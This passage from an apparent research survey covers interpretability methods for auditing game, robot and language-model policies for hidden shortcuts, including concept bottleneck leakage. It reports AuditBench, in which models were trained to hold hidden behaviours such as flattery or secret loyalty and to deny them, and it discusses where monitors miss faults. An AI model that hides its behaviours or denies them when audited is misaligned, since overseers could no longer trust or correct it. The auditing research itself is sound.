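All three studies use outcomes to decide which features matter, so the designers still define failure even though the concepts are discovered. A Pong agent that wins by following the enemy's paddle produces recordings full of successes, so a monitor like MIND would treat the shortcut as normal. Worse, if the feature for the enemy's paddle were stronger in games the agent won, SOUL could select it for strengthening.

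Robot policies have shortcuts of this kind too. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a vision-language-action policy can learn to identify its task from a cue in the scene and ignore the written instruction. It succeeds as long as the two agree, but follows the cue when they conflict.

The researchers traced this inside the network by blocking attention to the cue. In early layers, the cue shifted the policy's activations towards the wrong task, and policies differed in whether later layers corrected the shift. Their measure compares the activations with reference examples for the instructed task and for the task the cue suggests, so it works only when the cue is already known.

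Measuring behaviour in more detail can reveal faults that success rates hide. *Beyond Task Success* compares seven robot policies, including "world-action models", which also learn to predict how the scene will change. One of these, VLA-JEPA, succeeded in 97.1% of its attempts and π0.5 in 96.6%, but π0.5 moved objects it should have left alone about 19 times as far as VLA-JEPA did. The more detailed measures can also be misleading when used alone. In a harder set of tasks, π0.5's movements looked smooth partly because in 53% of attempts it failed while hardly moving.

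The study's classifier sorts features into those that memorise particular episodes, those that react to the present and those that predict the future. The study links predictive features to better handling of objects, but its own figures fit this poorly. Predictive features made up 53% of LingBot-VA's features for imagined future frames and only 6% of Cosmos's, yet Cosmos disturbed other objects the least of the seven policies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because LingBot-VA attempted only the longer tasks. Tracking the objects, rather than examining the features, revealed the disturbance.

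### Planted faults in language models and classifiers

A better test is to plant a fault, hide it from the investigators, and compare those who can use discovered concepts with those who can't. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

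With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a helper model to write varied openings for the target to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoder features gave little benefit on any type of target. An investigator with a good tool could still fail by hardly using it, mistaking noise for evidence, or not turning the evidence into a hypothesis.

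This result counts against dictionaries as an auditing tool, but it has limits. The features came from the target's activations on 50 generic prompts, so the feature for a rarely triggered behaviour might never have activated. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might use the features better.

Audit results also depend heavily on how researchers plant the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits, which don't use a model's internals, succeeded more often when the model stated its planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A Pong agent or a robot arm can't state a bias, so black-box methods may lose some of their advantage on such agents, but nobody has shown this.

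Older tests on image classifiers were also discouraging. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to rely on planted cues and tested three kinds of explanation, including one based on concept activations. None was effective when the user didn't already know the cue, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Explanations that highlight parts of the input could also suggest a cue that the classifier didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more encouraging results for some explanations, but its test compares models that rely on a cue with models that don't, and an auditor with a single agent has no cue-free version to compare it with.

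The most encouraging case is a text classifier. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained one to identify a person's profession from a biography, using data in which gender was an unintended cue. Their method, SHIFT, has three main steps:

1. Find the dictionary features that most affect the classifier's output. There were 67.
2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
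3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.

This removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender, using only data in which profession and gender were perfectly correlated. The method also doesn't require the person to know the cue beforehand.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) comes closest to comparing discovered concepts with a fixed list. On the same biographies, SHIFT reduced dependence on gender more than baselines including a concept bottleneck. But this version replaced the human judge with an automatic search for the features that most affected gender predictions on balanced data, so it needed gender labels. The experiment tests how well features can remove a known cue, but it doesn't test whether they help people find an unknown one.

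SHIFT also works best when an irrelevant feature looks irrelevant to the person inspecting it. Most people would agree that gender shouldn't determine someone's profession. The position of the opponent's paddle in Pong is harder to judge. A good player might reasonably watch it, so the person could easily decide to keep that feature.

### Game agents with known shortcuts

Suitable game agents already exist. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that was trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers then put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Training with the cheese placed at random within a larger region near the corner made the agent more likely to learn the right goal, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large.

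*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the internals of a maze agent trained with the cheese in a 5×5 region. The agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, so neither goal fully describes its behavior. The researchers chose this network because they already knew about the fault, so the study is a good investigation of a known shortcut but doesn't test whether examining internals can reveal an unknown one.

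In CoinRun, too, moving the reward, a coin, exposed the agent's shortcut before researchers analysed its internals. They then computed NMF factors on the altered levels. Several factors contained coins, some mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the researchers found the results inconclusive. A plot of the agent's value estimate over one episode was clearer, since the estimate rose far more when the end wall came into view.

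In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to work out what a game agent was trying to do. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. A hundred people saw a frame with an explanation and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

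| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Map of the pixels that most affect its next action | 22.5% |

Of the four explanations, the importance maps did worst, and the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. People were often overconfident, and how well they said they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. The explanation that showed a video of the agent's behaviour did clearly best. None of the four used discovered concepts, which would need to work better than a video to be worth the effort.

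*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) also describes a newer set of language-model agents with planted shortcuts. These agents learned by reinforcement to call a tool whenever a superficial cue appeared in the prompt, whether or not they needed the tool. The shortcut largely disappeared when the cue predicted the right tool less than about 80% of the time. Researchers can therefore control the shortcut's strength, which would make the agents useful for comparing auditing methods, but the study didn't use discovered concepts.

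A direct test on games would not be difficult. Researchers could train some Pong agents that follow the ball and others that follow the enemy's paddle, then give one group of investigators recordings alone, another a fixed list of concepts, and a third discovered features. They would also need to include agents that use no shortcut, to count how often each group reports one that isn't there.

### Side effects of removing a feature

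Even when investigators find the right feature, removing it can damage something else. Marks and colleagues warn that SHIFT may disrupt the signal the classifier is supposed to use. If a dictionary trained on ordinary Pong has merged the ball and the enemy's paddle into one feature, deleting that feature to remove the shortcut would also make it harder for the agent to follow the ball.

SOUL is unusual in reporting how often its retraining broke behavior that had worked. On average, 89% of the task attempts and manipulation steps that had gone well before the retraining still went well afterwards, so about one in nine did not. Some of these losses may be ordinary variation between runs, which rerunning the original policy would have measured. The retraining also corrected 40% of failed attempts and 78% of hallucinated steps. That makes it worthwhile for an unreliable policy, but for one that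 already succeeds 97% of the time, losing one success in nine would create far more failures than the correction could fix.

Strengthening the success features also helped limit the damage, since clean success fell from 52.2% to 48.3% without that part of the objective. The *Understanding RL Vision* edits to the CoinRun agent were more precise, perhaps because buzzsaws and coins look different and appear in different places. But the researchers could check that precision only because the game records what kills the agent. Counting failures by cause is a sensible minimum check for any edit, because the overall success rate can stay level while one kind of failure replaces another.

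### Information that leaks through concept values

Discovered concepts can also be used to build a new concept bottleneck, though extra information can get through it, as with other learned bottlenecks. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) studies this problem, called leakage, in classifiers with a concept bottleneck.

Leakage mostly occurs when the concepts are soft, meaning the model passes on a probability such as 0.93 instead of a yes or no. Suppose a Pong policy's only concept is "ball high". The concept's value might be 0.93 when the enemy's paddle is also high and 0.88 when it isn't. Both count as yes, but the part of the policy that chooses the move can use the difference as a signal of the enemy's position.

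*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the output to predict, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the soft ones, and H the remaining uncertainty. If "ball high" leaves two moves equally likely and the exact probability settles which is right, the leakage is one bit.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that soft concept values leaked information even when the concepts were unrelated to the task. Random concepts also leaked, and adding more of them increased the leakage. This happens because a soft concept records how far an input lies from a boundary, and enough of these distances will locate the input, whatever the boundaries mean. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports leakage even from empty concepts.

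Training the concepts before the task, adding unlabelled dimensions to absorb the extra information, and removing correlations between concepts each failed to prevent leakage completely. Passing on only a yes or no for each concept blocks the most obvious route for leakage, though Almudévar and colleagues regard this as an ad hoc fix. They also note that models that represent each concept as a vector may leak more than ordinary bottlenecks, because a vector has more room for other information.

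Later researchers disagree about how much this matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task, and defends leakage in general. It can be reasonable to tolerate leakage when a vocabulary is incomplete and accuracy matters most. But someone trying to find out what a policy depends on needs to see the information missing from the vocabulary.

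*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by scrambling the concepts and checking whether the model still predicts the class. A model that relies on what the concepts mean should then do no better than chance, so doing better indicates leakage. The paper's proposed design showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" bottleneck, which does without human concept labels, leaked strongly because it uses continuous values.

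Discovered features are usually continuous and unlabelled too. The formula above needs the correct value c of each concept, which an unnamed feature doesn't have. A policy that takes thousands of feature strengths as input could therefore be as opaque as the original network, with no standard way to measure the problem. Rogers and colleagues' dictionary predicted failure as well as the raw activations did, which makes it useful for warning of failures but also shows how much information from the activations passes through it.

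Naming features doesn't entirely prevent leakage. MIND records only whether each feature is active, not how strongly, which should reduce leakage. But for π0.5, its monitor reads 4,425 features that share only 31 names, an average of about 143 per name. The monitor can use differences between features with the same name, but the explanation omits those differences because it adds the features together under that name.

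Those differences can be large. When Ahmed and colleagues held one OpenVLA feature, named for movement along −x, at a high value, the share of steps in that direction rose from 8% to 99%. When they pushed along the sum of all the features with that name, the share reached only 20%. A reader who sees "−x" in an explanation can't tell which effect to expect. Refitting the monitor with one feature per name would show how much of its accuracy comes from differences between features that share a name.
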